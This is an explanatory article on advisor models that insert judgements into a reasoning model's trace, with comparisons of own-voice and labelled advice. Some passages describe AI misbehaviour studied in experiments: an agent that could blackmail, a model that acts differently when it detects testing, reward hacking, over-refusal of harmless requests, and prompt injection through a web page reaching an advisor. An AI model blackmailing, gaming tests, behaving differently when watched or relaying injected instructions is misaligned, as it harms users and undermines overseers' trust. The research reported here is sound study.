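# Inserting an advisor model's judgements into another model's reasoning before it answers

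## Reasoning traces, advisors and the places where advice can enter

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before its final answer. The trace can contain calculations, guesses and abandoned attempts, and companies usually hide it from their users. Because the answer depends on the trace, a second model, the advisor, can influence the answer by adding text to the trace or next to it. The model that receives this text and writes the answer is the reasoner. The text the advisor supplies is its judgement, which may be a verdict, a probability, a preference or a plan. Companies already sell such systems. People disagree about whether the judgement should reach the reasoner at all and, if so, whether it should appear as the reasoner's own thought or as a message from someone else.

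### How earlier text shapes the answer

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software that runs it picks one, adds it to the end, and the step repeats on a text one token longer. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives a formal version. For a model M and a question q, each token of the trace is

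rᵢ = M([q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁])

and once the trace r is complete, each token of the answer is

aⱼ = M([q, r, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁])

where the square brackets mean joining pieces of text end to end. Every earlier token is an input to every later step, and the formula has no slot for where a token came from. If someone replaces the fifth sentence of a trace, the model computes the sixth from the replacement.

Writing out its reasoning helps a model reach an answer. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can only compute so much in a single step, so it writes down an intermediate result and uses it as input for the next step. In an experiment in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers stopped a model partway through its reasoning and immediately asked for the answer. Accuracy was 0.14 after the second step and 0.27 after the third, and reached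 0.56 only with the complete chain.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measured how much text in the trace affects the next choice. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, which had to move through a small grid, pick up a key and reach a goal behind a locked door. They gave the model a description of one position, followed by the opening part of its reasoning about another position where it had chosen a different move, and made it name a move immediately. The model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move it had originally chosen after the transplanted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally chosen for the position in the prompt.

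A second test added one sentence to the model's reasoning, asserting that its second-choice move was correct. The model switched every time when the probability it had so far given to the move it would otherwise have chosen was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the leading move in 9.6% of cases. The model had to answer immediately, so these figures measure the effect of the added text before further reasoning could correct for it.

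However, some of the computation never appears in the trace. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that a model can work out more without written reasoning if its underlying model predicts text better, or after some changes of architecture. Hashim describes a press report that OpenAI had changed the architecture of its Astra model to let it do more within each step. The company's chief scientist replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. If that is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning, and an advisor's text can still influence that part. A model that settled more questions within a single step would have less written reasoning for inserted text to influence.

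### One stream of text, divided by tags

A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives one continuous string containing the developer's instructions, the user's messages, web pages and other material fetched by tools, and the model's own earlier words. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the role tags that software adds to divide this string. Each tag marks the text after it as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model, with a separate tag for the model's thinking. Developers want the model to follow the user's text as instructions, treat a tool's text as data, and treat thinking text as private working whose conclusions it can act on, but models sometimes confuse these roles.

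OpenAI (2025) publishes the format for its gpt-oss models. The format splits the model's output into an "analysis" channel for the reasoning trace, a "commentary" channel mainly for tool calls, and a "final" channel for the answer. It also defines five roles, listed here from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, assistant (the model) and tool. When instructions conflict, the model should follow this ranking. An instruction in the assistant role therefore outranks the same instruction in a tool result, so the role used to deliver advice affects the advice's priority.

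A worked example in the same document shows the single string in use. A user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The string then contains the model's line of analysis about needing a weather function, the call to that function, the function's result (sunny, 20 degrees), and a marker that opens the model's next message. When the model writes its answer, its own analysis and the function's result are both earlier text in the string.

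Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, points out that the thinking tags are special tokens but the reasoning between them is ordinary text. The model doesn't have to write the tags itself. Ronacher describes software for running a DeepSeek model that turns thinking on by writing the opening tag into the model's turn, and turns it off by writing the closing tag. A prefill is text that someone else writes into the model's turn and that the model must continue from. It can be a single tag or several paragraphs of reasoning, although users of closed models generally cannot write inside the thinking tags.

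Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, supply a compact notation for what happens when someone adds text to a trace. Let M be the reasoner, q the question, r the part of the trace that M has written so far, and s the inserted advice. M continues from the joined text, and its answer a is a sample from

M( · | q, [r, s])

where the dot stands for whatever M writes next and the bar means "given". M can write more reasoning before it answers, and that is its opportunity to examine s. When r is empty, the advice stands at the very start of the trace. Text that M generated itself is on-policy text. Text from elsewhere is off-policy, and it may be text that M would seldom have produced.

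The notation leaves out the tags that separate the prompt from the trace. When r is empty, little more than a tag or two separates a sentence at the end of the prompt from the same sentence at the start of the trace. Much of the argument about advisors is over whether the sentence belongs in the prompt or in the trace.

### Why a reasoner might need an advisor

The most common commercial motive is cost. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) recommends pairing Opus, a large and expensive model, with a cheaper model, Sonnet or Haiku. The cheaper model carries out the whole task and consults Opus on decisions it cannot reasonably resolve. This saves money because Opus writes little. According to the documentation of Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, advice is typically 400 to 700 tokens long, and the cheaper model generates the rest of the output at its lower rate. The benefit shrinks as the cheaper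 model's ability approaches the advisor's.

A weaker model can also usefully advise a stronger one. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, trained small open-weight models to advise larger ones from OpenAI and Google, and rewarded the advisor for the quality of the larger model's output. In translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, a trained advisor raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8, compared with 51.6 for a human expert. In another task, each user wanted reviews of a particular length, which the prompt did not state. The advisor learned these preferences from the rewards alone, and the pair scored 0.94 out of 1. The advisor did not significantly improve results on a standard set of mathematics problems, which the researchers attributed to its having nothing useful to add.

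Li and Goyal add a safety motive. A person or monitoring model that notices reasoning heading somewhere harmful could redirect it instead of stopping it.

### The design choices

Suppose a city closed a bridge for repairs on 10 March, and the reasoner is asked whether it will reopen by 1 June, with the options (A) yes and (B) no. The reasoner has written that such repairs take about ten weeks, which points to A, but the advisor's judgement is B. A developer could deliver that judgement in any of three voices, and the remaining design choices tend to differ with the voice.

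| Design choice | The reasoner's own thought | A tool result | A line in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose voice it is in | The reasoner's, in the first person | The advisor's, under the tool's name | The user's or developer's, reporting the advisor |
| Where it stands | Inside the trace: at the start, at a turning point or at the end | Between two stretches of the reasoner's text | Before the trace |
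| When it arrives | Before or during the reasoning | Mid-task, after a call | Before any attempt, after a first attempt, or every few steps |
| Who decides to ask | The developer | Usually the reasoner | The developer |
| What the advisor receives | The instructions, or the trace so far | The whole transcript, or a prompt that the reasoner writes | The question, with or without a first attempt |
| Form: bare verdict | "So it's B." | "B." | "Another model answered B." |
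| Form: probability | "I'd put B at 80%." | "B, 80%." | "Another model put B at 80%." |
| Form: verdict with reasons | "The steel only arrives on 3 June, so it's B." | "B. The steel only arrives on 3 June." | "Another model answered B, because the steel only arrives on 3 June." |
| Form: plan | "I should check when the steel arrives." | "Check when the steel arrives." | "Another model suggests checking when the steel arrives." |

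Own-voice insertion needs a rule for when to add text. The method in *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* checks the latest tokens of the trace for a trigger, such as the marker that opens the thinking or a word like "wait", and inserts its text there. It rephrases reminders in the first person, so "Ensure the answer…" becomes "I should ensure the answer…". Of the positions tested, the start of the trace worked best.

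An advisor that gives advice before the reasoner attempts a problem has to predict where the reasoner will go wrong. Asawa and colleagues therefore also tried having the advisor comment on a first attempt, which is closer to checking. They expected this to guard against harmful advice, but it was not enough by itself. On a set of tax calculations, GPT-4.1 mini was right 64.8% of the time alone, 52.0% with comments from an untrained advisor, and 76.8% with comments from a trained one. For longer software tasks, they supplied new advice every five steps, and they note that the reasoner could instead request it through a tool call.

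A reasoner that decides when to consult its advisor may not do so when it needs help. In Anthropic's tests, Haiku consulted its advisor too rarely on coding work, and a short reminder after its first turn raised the share of tasks it passed by about 7 percentage points. The same reminder slightly lowered Opus's results. It could also bring the advice too soon. On work where the first consultation normally came at the seventh turn or later, a reminder at the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points.

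In that product the reasoner controls only the timing. Its call is empty, and the server sends the advisor the full transcript. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, has a different default. According to its documentation, the reasoner writes a prompt for the advisor, which also receives its own earlier exchanges with that reasoner. A developer can choose to forward the whole conversation instead. In the bridge example, a reasoner writing its own prompt might have overlooked the steel's delivery date and therefore left it out. An advisor with the full transcript would have the date, along with the ten-week estimate that misled the reasoner.

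Placement also affects how long advice lasts. OpenAI tells developers to drop the trace once the model has given its final answer, so a judgement inside it would normally disappear before the next question. A line in the prompt stays in the conversation. Anthropic has developers send the advisor's results back on later turns, so those stay too.

### Intuitions and reasoned judgements

A verdict or probability given without the reasoning behind it is an intuition, and it gives the reasoner little to check. With a claim such as "the steel arrives on 3 June", the reasoner may be able to find the date in the question or look it up with a tool, and it can examine the step from late steel to a late reopening. If the advice is only "B", the reasoner can either solve the problem again from the beginning or weight the verdict by how reliable the advisor has been. To weight the verdict this way, it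 needs some sign that there is an advisor.

A probability from the advisor helps a little, because the reasoner can combine it with its own. If the reasoner puts B at 30%, the advisor puts it at 80%, and the two have been equally reliable, a simple average gives 55% and the reasoner's answer changes to B. But that result depends on assuming equal reliability, and the advisor's 80% is not evidence for that assumption.

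An advisor may reason at length and still deliver a verdict without reasons. Anthropic's tool discards the advisor's thinking before the result returns, so the reasoner receives only the reasons repeated in the advice itself. The reasoner may also ignore the reasons it does receive. *The Last Word Often Wins* found that a model given a finished chain of reasoning tends to go by the answer stated in it, without retracing the steps. Reasons allow the model to check a verdict, but a verdict with reasons may often affect it in much the same way as a verdict alone. The hardest case for the reasoner is a verdict without reasons written in the reasoner's own voice, such as "So it's B", because it has no steps to check and no label to suggest that checking is needed.

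Advocates of own-voice insertion would write the advisor's judgement into the trace in the first person, so that the reasoner builds on it as it would on its own earlier steps. Advocates of labelled advice would send it as a message from a named outside party, so that the reasoner can weigh it against its own work. Others would insert nothing, so that anyone who reads the trace to oversee the model reads only what the model wrote.

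## The case for writing the advice as the model's own thought

A developer writes the prompt before the reasoner has made any mistakes. In the bridge example, the prompt could include a general warning to check delivery dates, but the reasoner may write several hundred words between reading it and assuming that the repairs take ten weeks. Someone who can write inside the trace can put the relevant sentence directly after the bad assumption, and the model then has to continue from that sentence. Advocates of own-voice insertion also argue that a reasoner relies more on its own working, which includes any sentence inserted in the trace, than on outside messages, which it still has to evaluate. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that models treat such inserted sentences as their own decisions.

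The argument is most persuasive if models are poor at noticing their own errors but can change course when the text prompts them to. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) supports this. The researchers collected 15,200 traces from four open-weight models and generated 27,568 alternative continuations. The models solved fewer than 40% of the problems they had got wrong, even when given the location of the error. However, inserting expressions of uncertainty, written as percentages, steered the reasoning away from wrong paths. The researchers suggest using an outside monitor to detect errors and inserted text to help the model recover. They tested general instruction-tuned models, so the result may not carry over fully to models trained to reason at length.

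### How Thinking Intervention works

The method in *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* runs a small function alongside the model. Before each new token, the function receives the question q and the reasoning so far, r, and returns one of two results:

intervene(q, r) = "no change", or a revised trace r′

If the function returns "no change", the model writes its next token as usual. Otherwise r′ replaces the reasoning so far, and the model continues from r′. In the simplest case r′ is [r, s], the existing reasoning with the inserted text s at the end. The definition also allows the function to delete or rewrite existing reasoning. This requires no retraining, and the model does not start again from the question.

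For the instruction-following tests, GPT-4o read each user's request, picked out its firm requirements and wrote a reminder to insert in the model's reasoning. For the tests of safety and conflicting instructions, the researchers wrote a single sentence and used it for every question. They also tried having a second model read the trace and edit it.

### Results against prompting

IFEval tests instruction-following with about 500 requests whose requirements a program can check, such as a ban on commas. The researchers put the same reminder either in the prompt or, with "I should" added, at the start of the trace, which allows a close comparison. A second test, SEP, hides an unrelated instruction in the data for a task and measures how often the model correctly ignores it. The table gives percentages for three open-weight reasoning models. R1-Qwen-32B and R1-Llama-70B are smaller models trained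 to imitate DeepSeek R1.

| Test and model | No reminder | Reminder in the prompt | Reminder in the trace | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, R1-Qwen-32B | 70.4 | 75.2 | 77.1 | 77.6 |
| IFEval, QwQ-32B | 79.3 | 81.3 | 82.3 | 82.4 |
| IFEval, R1-Llama-70B | 79.9 | 82.1 | 80.4 | 82.4 |
| SEP, R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8 | 46.2 | 50.2 | 66.4 |
| SEP, QwQ-32B | 22.2 | 36.2 | 31.4 | 43.4 |
| SEP, R1-Llama-70B | 34.2 | 50.4 | 52.8 | 65.8 |

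Moving the reminder from the prompt into the trace usually helped, but the gains on IFEval were small. Of the six models tested, four scored 0.9 to 2.6 percentage points higher with the reminder in the trace, one scored the same and one scored lower. On SEP, QwQ-32B did better with the reminder in the prompt.

The last column is better evidence for insertion. Using both reminders gave the best score in eleven of the twelve cases across the two tests and six models, so the inserted sentence helped even when the prompt already contained a reminder. Part of the gain may come from repetition, since the model reads the reminder twice.

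The researchers also tried to shorten the reasoning on 500 mathematics problems, and whether the reminder worked better in the trace or the prompt evidently depended on the model. R1-Qwen-32B used an average of 3,101 tokens without a reminder, 2,718 when the prompt asked it not to think too much, and 2,388 when a similar sentence opened its trace. With both, it used 1,891 tokens, and accuracy fell by 1.2 points. QwQ-32B again responded more to the prompt, which cut its reasoning from 3,926 tokens to 3,454. The sentence in its trace cut it only to 3,781.

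The largest effects came from safety tests. Without a reminder, the R1 models refused fewer than 20% of the unsafe requests in a test called XSTest. Opening the trace with "I am a helpful, respectful and honest assistant" raised their refusal rate by more than 40 percentage points. In the larger models, the share of harmless requests answered fell by less than 2 points.

### The attention measurements

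The researchers explain these results by attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token contributes when a model computes the next one. They gave R1-Qwen-14B one request it ought to refuse, adding either "You are a safe assistant" at the end of the prompt or "I am a safe assistant" just after the tag that opens the thinking. The model refused only in the second case. Its later reasoning also gave considerably more weight to the safety sentence in the thinking than to the one in the prompt, which received little.

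This is weak evidence for a general claim that models attend more to their own reasoning. It covers one request to one model, and the weights come only from the final layer. The refusal was also only a few sentences long, so the inserted sentence made up a large part of the text the model could attend to, while the other trace ran for many paragraphs. The higher weight could therefore be partly a result of the refusal and not its cause.

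### Searching for better opening text

If a sentence at the start of the trace has this much influence, its wording matters. *ThinkPilot* (Li, Lin et al., 2025) replaces hand-written sentences with an automatic search. A language model first writes a few candidate openings in the first person, such as "Ok, let's think concisely." The reasoner attempts a set of tasks with each opening, and the search keeps the openings that score best. A language model then combines their features into new openings. It also picks some openings at random and writes two variants of each, one that strengthens a particular reasoning behaviour and one that weakens it. The reasoner then tests the new openings, and the cycle repeats until it reaches a set number of rounds or a target score.

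The six possible behaviours are identifying the task, planning, recalling knowledge, working step by step, flagging uncertainty and concluding. According to a panel of three language models, openings produced the intended behaviour more than 80% of the time for planning, but only about 50 to 70% of the time for flagging uncertainty.

The search found much better text than people had written. On IFEval, R1-Qwen-32B scored 75.4% alone in these tests, 77.1% with Thinking Intervention and 81.8% with ThinkPilot's opening. Li and colleagues also compared their openings with prompts from DSPy, an automatic prompt optimiser. Over four mathematics and science tests, a small R1 model averaged 54.4% with DSPy and 57.1% with ThinkPilot, which also used about a third fewer tokens. For QwQ-32B, accuracy differed by only 0.7 points, but ThinkPilot still used far fewer tokens. An optimised opening therefore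 seems to improve on an optimised prompt mainly by shortening the reasoning.

A bad opening can make a model perform worse. On a hard instruction-following test, QwQ-32B scored 35.6% alone, 47.5% with openings built from the behaviours that suited the task, and 30.6% with openings built from the other behaviours. When Li and colleagues repeated Thinking Intervention's safety test on smaller models, R1-Qwen-7B went from answering 100% of harmless requests to answering 34.5%. The safety sentence also lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a mathematics test from 93.0% to 46.4%. ThinkPilot's openings avoided nearly all of this loss because the search had tested them first.

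Li and colleagues acknowledge that an opening is fixed once the reasoning begins, so it has the same weakness as a prompt. Only text inserted partway through can be based on what the reasoner has written.

### Inserting text partway through the trace

In 2026, researchers compared three ways of editing a trace while the model was still writing it. In targeted substitution, when a listed phrase appears, software cuts the trace there, adds a prepared sentence and lets the model continue. Random insertion adds the same prepared sentences regardless of what the model has written. After each word, there is a small, fixed chance of an insertion, which the researchers set so that insertions came about a tenth of the trace apart. Resampling adds no outside text. When a listed phrase appears, the model writes the passage again, up to ten times, until the phrase is gone.

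In five settings, the researchers counted how often the model ended up behaving as intended. In one, DeepSeek R1 acted as an agent that could blackmail someone, and the listed phrases included "leverage" and "pressure". Another used a model that had learned in training to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) whenever it thought it was being tested. Its cue was the name "Wood Labs" in the prompt. In one run, it noticed the name and began a sentence with "Wait, but". The software replaced those words with a statement that this was clearly deployment and not an evaluation, and the model accepted the statement and left the hints out. In a third setting, on reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), the software looked for "cheat" and for mentions of the expected outputs.

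To make the comparison with prompting fair, the researchers also searched for a good sentence to add to the user's message. They ran each candidate about five times, wrote new ones based on the best, and repeated this for a few rounds. One such sentence for blackmail was a request to think step by step about what was ethically right. Editing the trace improved on the optimised prompt alone. This is the most direct evidence that insertion can do something prompting cannot, but with only about five runs per candidate, a more thorough search might have found stronger prompts.

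Random insertion did best in most settings, and targeted substitution did best only on reward hacking. Allowing more interventions did not improve resampling, because the model tended to express the same intention in new words. In a different experiment, resampling was the stronger method, and opponents of insertion rely on that result.

The failure analysis helps explain why targeting did poorly. Of 30 failures of targeted substitution, all from a setting about harmful requests, 83% happened because the model phrased its thought in words that were not on the list, so the software inserted nothing. Random insertion cannot fail this way because it does not depend on recognising particular phrases. In the other 17%, the reasoning followed the inserted text but the final answer did not. The researchers suspect that targeting worked for reward hacking because phrases such as "expected.json" are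 unusually good signs of what the model is about to do.

The inserted sentences also fit almost anywhere in a trace, because a reminder to behave ethically makes sense at any point, so exact timing matters little. In the blackmail setting, results were similar for average gaps between insertions ranging from 3% to 12% of the trace.

Other work suggests that inserting the advice early still matters. In *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention*, R1-Qwen-32B, which also had a safety reminder in its prompt, refused about 70% of unsafe requests when the inserted sentence came at the start of the trace and about 50% when it came later. The researchers think reasoning becomes harder to redirect once a model has spent a long time on a bad path. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used a scoring model to check each step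 of a trace and inserted "Wait, think safely" when a step scored too low. Intervening only in the first one to three steps was usually enough to keep the rest of the trace safe.

These findings are more consistent than they first appear. A single sentence works best near the start, and random insertion normally places one early and then repeats it. The findings don't support the claim that insertion works because it comes at the moment the reasoning drifts. For general reminders, early placement and repetition seem to matter more.

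### When the text differs for each question

Nearly all of this inserted text was fixed in advance, or at least general. The IFEval reminders changed with each request, but they only restated what the user had asked for. An advisor's judgement, by contrast, adds something the reasoner may not have, and it may be wrong. Researchers can test a fixed sentence on hundreds of examples before anyone relies on it, as Li and colleagues did, but they can't do this with a judgement written for a single question.

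Specific text may also work better than general text. Ghosal and colleagues found that "Wait, think again" failed to redirect unsafe reasoning, while phrases that mentioned safety succeeded. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) tested wrong answers by inserting text into incorrect traces at points between 20% and 90% of the way through. Some insertions were general, such as "Wait, let me double-check", and others supplied outside information relevant to the problem. Larger models benefited more from the relevant information. A general reminder to reflect helps only if the model can already reach the right answer by itself, which it can't do when it lacks a necessary fact.

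Timing probably matters more for such text, because a specific remark can contradict what the reasoner has just written. Suppose the reasoner has written, "Repairs take about ten weeks, so the bridge will reopen around 19 May." "So it's B" would not follow from that, and the reasoner might well treat it as a slip and go back to A. The inserted text could acknowledge the change of direction: "Wait, the steel only arrives on 3 June, so it can't reopen by 1 June." Or the software could cut the trace back to before the ten-week estimate and insert the delivery date there. In either case, the advisor has to see the trace before writing, which adds cost and delay.

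*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that cuts the trace back in this way. At intervals, a copy of the reasoner reads the trace and extracts the reasoner's current position, such as the moves it has made through a maze. A program checks these against the rules while the original continues writing. If the program finds a violation, the system discards everything written since the copy was made, adds feedback about the specific error and resumes from there. A developer can present the feedback as a tool's response or as the model's own thought, beginning with a word like "Wait". After five failed corrections, the system gives up and reports that it has no solution.

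The feedback raised the chance of a correct answer by 32.6 percentage points on mazes and by 7.9 on questions about maps. With the same checks and up to four attempts, the system solved 97.9% of mazes when it intervened during the reasoning and 88.8% when it waited for an answer. This is better evidence for correcting errors as they occur than anything in the experiments with fixed reminders. However, the feedback came from programs that can prove a move is illegal, and an advisor's opinion is seldom that reliable. The figures also measure only the value of feedback and its timing, so they aren't evidence for using the model's own voice rather than a tool response.

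Grammatical person matters little, even when the advice is meant to pass as the reasoner's own thought. Thinking Intervention changed "I am" to "You are" in its safety sentence, and results on XSTest moved by less than 3 points. In one trace, the model briefly continued in the second person and then went back to "I".

Length and manner can matter more. In *MentorCollab*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had large reasoning models help small models that normally write short solutions. When earlier methods let the large model write into the small model's text, the small model picked up the large one's long-winded habit of questioning itself. With a limit of 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B-Base solved 43.6% of a set of mathematics problems alone, but 26.4% when Qwen3-14B wrote into its text under one of these methods. Much of the drop came from hitting the token limit. When a related Qwen3-8B pairing had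 2,048 tokens, the same method raised accuracy from 44.2% to 56.2%.

### Second models that work while the reasoner writes

Wang and colleagues' own method is the closest of these systems to a live advisor writing in the reasoner's voice. At randomly chosen points, the software compares the next word each model would write. If the words differ, both models write a 16-token continuation. In one version, the small model then picks a continuation without being told which model wrote it. In the other, a small trained classifier decides whether to follow the large model. Either way, the small model carries on from the chosen text. Because the large model continues the same sentence, its text fits what comes before. Accuracy improved in 12 of 15 settings, with an average gain of 3.0% across all settings. But a 16-token fragment is a suggestion about the next step and rarely a judgement on the whole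 question. Most of the small models were also not reasoning models.

Having a second model rewrite the trace has worked less well. In the safety tests for Thinking Intervention, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct edited R1-Qwen-32B's reasoning. In most comparisons this worked no better than the fixed sentence, and it took more compute. The editor was much smaller than the model it was correcting, so a stronger one might have done better.

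Other systems use a second model to decide when to insert text and leave the wording fixed. In *SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a fast model reads the trace about every 256 tokens and estimates the probability that something has gone wrong, for example that the reasoner has noticed missing information but is still trying to answer. This probability is an intuition, but the reasoner never sees it. If it is high, the system inserts a prepared reminder inside special tags. The reasoner is told in its instructions that a monitor may insert such reminders. If the problem continues, the system writes into the trace, without tags, that the question cannot be answered as stated, then ends the thinking and begins the final answer with "I don't know".

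On a subset of the tests, Qwen3-8B declined 72% of unanswerable questions without help, 74% with reminders and 92% once takeovers were allowed. An advocate of own-voice insertion could point out that nearly all of the improvement came with the unlabelled takeover text rather than the labelled reminders. But the comparison is not a fair one, because a takeover also prevents any further reasoning and supplies the first words of the answer. Some takeovers were mistaken, and the reasoner had no chance to correct them. Across the full tests, the share of answerable questions that Qwen3-8B wrongly declined rose from 2.4% to 8.0%.

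## The case for advice that arrives labelled as someone else's

Suppose the reasoner in the bridge example puts the chance of B, that the bridge is still closed on 1 June, at 30%. It then receives a one-letter verdict: "B". Whether it should change its answer depends on who sent the verdict. If the advisor is right about such questions 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the reasoner's, the verdict multiplies the odds of B by 0.80/0.20:

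(0.30 / 0.70) × (0.80 / 0.20) ≈ 1.71

Odds of 1.71 to 1 are a probability of 63%, so the reasoner should switch to B. If the advisor is right only 60% of the time, the odds are

(0.30 / 0.70) × (0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.64

which is a probability of 39%, and the reasoner should stay with A.

The advice is the same letter in both cases, and the only difference is the information the reasoner has about the advisor. Writing "So it's B" in the reasoner's own voice removes that information. It also makes new evidence read like a summary of evidence already in the trace. This is the main argument for labelled advice. Nobody expects a language model to do the calculation each time, but source labels do change how much advice models follow, and without a label a model can't adjust for the source.

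A labelled message leaves a record, so someone investigating a wrong answer can find what the advisor contributed and when. It also works with closed models, because it can be sent as a tool result or a line in the prompt. Users of these models generally can't write inside the thinking tags. According to Anthropic, Claude models from version 4.6 onwards also reject prefills, so a developer can't start even the visible part of their answer.

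### Marked passages inside the trace

Labelled text can still go inside the reasoning trace. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this with search results in *Search-o1*. They had noticed that the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote "perhaps" an average of more than 30 times per hard science question, often because it lacked a fact. Searching once at the start helped little, since different steps needed different facts.

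In their system, the model can write a search query between two special markers at any point in its reasoning. When the software detects the closing marker, it pauses the model and runs the search. Whole web pages would disrupt the reasoning, so the same model reads them in a separate pass, together with the query and the reasoning so far, and writes a short extract. The software inserts only the extract, between a second pair of markers, and the reasoning resumes. In one example, the model had to count the carbon atoms in the product of a three-step reaction, and it looked up the structure of one compound because it did not know it.

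The extract therefore appears where an own-voice insertion would, but the model can still identify it as coming from a search. The model isn't given the pages, so it can't check the extract against them. Labelled advice has the same limit, because the label identifies the source of a claim but doesn't supply the evidence for it.

### How Anthropic's advisor tool works

Anthropic released its advisor tool in April 2026. The reasoner starts the exchange with an empty call to the tool. A developer can encourage calls in the prompt, but several of the newest Claude models reject the setting that forces a model to use a particular tool, so the reasoner still decides whether to call the advisor.

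The server then runs the advisor under instructions written by Anthropic. The advisor receives the transcript as quoted material, including the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the earlier turns, the tool results and whatever the reasoner has written so far in the current turn. It has no tools, so it can't open a file that the reasoner hasn't opened. The reasoner receives the advice, without the advisor's thinking, as a result under the advisor's name, and then continues. If the call fails, the reasoner gets an error message and continues without advice.

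In the documentation's example, a user asks for a program that shares work among several workers and shuts down cleanly. The advisor recommends a design and warns about the order of the shutdown steps. The reasoner then presents the code to the user, saying "I'm using a channel-based coordination pattern" without mentioning the advisor. The transcript shows that the design came from the advisor, but someone who read only the answer would think it was the reasoner's own.

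Anthropic requires the advisor to be at least as capable as the reasoner, and its suggested instructions for coding tasks accordingly tell the reasoner to give the advice serious weight. The reasoner may depart from the advice if a recommended step fails, or if a primary source, such as a file, contradicts a specific claim. A pass on a test the reasoner ran itself isn't a good enough reason to depart from the advice, because the test may not cover the problem the advice addresses.

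If the reasoner has already found evidence against the advice, the instructions also call for it to consult the advisor again rather than quietly switch to the advisor's view. The reasoner should set out what it found and what the advisor suggested, and ask which consideration decides the matter. Because the call itself is empty, the reasoner presumably has to write this question in its own text first, so that the advisor can find it in the transcript.

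Suppose the reasoner has read a notice that gives 3 May as the steel's arrival date, and the advisor gives 3 June. A reasoner following these instructions would cite the notice and query the advisor again. If the advisor's claim had appeared in the trace as the reasoner's own thought, the reasoner could still detect the contradiction, but it would have no advisor to query.

Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, the documentation for its coding product Claude Code, similarly states that Claude generally follows the advice but raises the conflict when its own evidence contradicts a specific claim. The documentation describes how the product should behave but doesn't report how often it behaves that way.

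An advisor that reads the whole transcript may also be misled by text in it. Anthropic found that the best way to shorten the advice was to address the advisor directly in a line of the user's message. A web page in the transcript might contain such a line too. If the advisor followed it, the page's suggestion would reach the reasoner under the advisor's name, with more authority than the page had. Presenting the transcript as quoted material may reduce this risk.

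Anthropic published good results at launch. On a set of 300 programming problems in nine languages, Sonnet with Opus as its advisor scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone, and each task cost 11.9% less. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web, Haiku's score rose from 19.7% to 41.2%.

However, the advised models in these tests had their thinking turned off. The results are evidence that labelled advice helps a model partway through a task, but they don't show how that advice interacts with a reasoning trace. In the programming test, Sonnet without an advisor had thinking turned on, while the advised Sonnet had it off and used Anthropic's suggested instructions. The 2.7-point difference therefore reflects the combined effect of adding the advisor, using those instructions and turning thinking off.

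### Advice the developer cannot read

The argument about keeping a record assumes that the developer can read the advice. With Anthropic's tool, that depends on the advisor model. Opus 4.8 returns plain text, while the newer Opus 5.5 returns an encrypted block, which the server decrypts for the reasoner but not for the developer. Claude Code users can likewise open the advice only when the advisor returns it in readable form.

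With an encrypted block, the developer still knows when a consultation took place, which model gave the advice and how many tokens it used. But if the final answer is wrong, the developer can't tell whether the advisor was wrong or the reasoner ignored good advice. No one outside Anthropic can check whether the reasoner raised a conflict when it should have.

This is one company's choice, and labelled advice doesn't require it. OpenRouter returns the text of the advice and the name of the model that wrote it, and lets developers use any model it offers as the advisor. By default the reasoner writes the question, so the question is on record too. A developer who stays with Anthropic's tool can choose Opus 4.8 and accept an older advisor.

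Labelling advice also has less of an advantage over inserting it in the model's own voice than advocates of labels suggest. A developer who inserts text into a trace can keep a copy, and so knows more about what the advice said than a developer who receives it encrypted. The advantage of a label is that it stays in the conversation, so a later reader who has only the transcript can see that someone else contributed.

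### Asking for more consultations

Like Haiku, some other models consult their advisors too rarely. When Asawa and colleagues made their advisor available to the reasoner as a tool, frontier models rarely called it. Besides the early reminder described above, Anthropic tested a strict rule to consult the advisor before changing any file.

| Change | Reasoner and work | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
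| Reminder | Haiku 4.5 | About 7 points higher |
| Reminder | Sonnet | No measurable effect |
| Reminder | Opus | Slightly lower |
| Reminder | Work where the first consultation normally came at turn 7 or later | 3 to 4 points lower |
| Strict rule | Haiku 4.5, coding | About 7.5 points higher |
| Strict rule | Haiku 4.5, web browsing | About 4 points lower |
| Strict rule | Opus, tasks where it had consulted too little | About 7 to 10 points higher |
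| Strict rule | Opus, a mixture of tasks | Roughly no change |

Models followed the reminder so readily that they may have consulted the advisor too early. Haiku consulted it immediately in 98% of the attempts that included the reminder, and Sonnet in 74%. The reasoner may not have read the relevant files by the second turn, which would leave the advisor with little information, and an early consultation can replace a later, better-informed one. On a browsing task where the reasoner already consulted its advisor in 86% of runs, the reminder did no harm.

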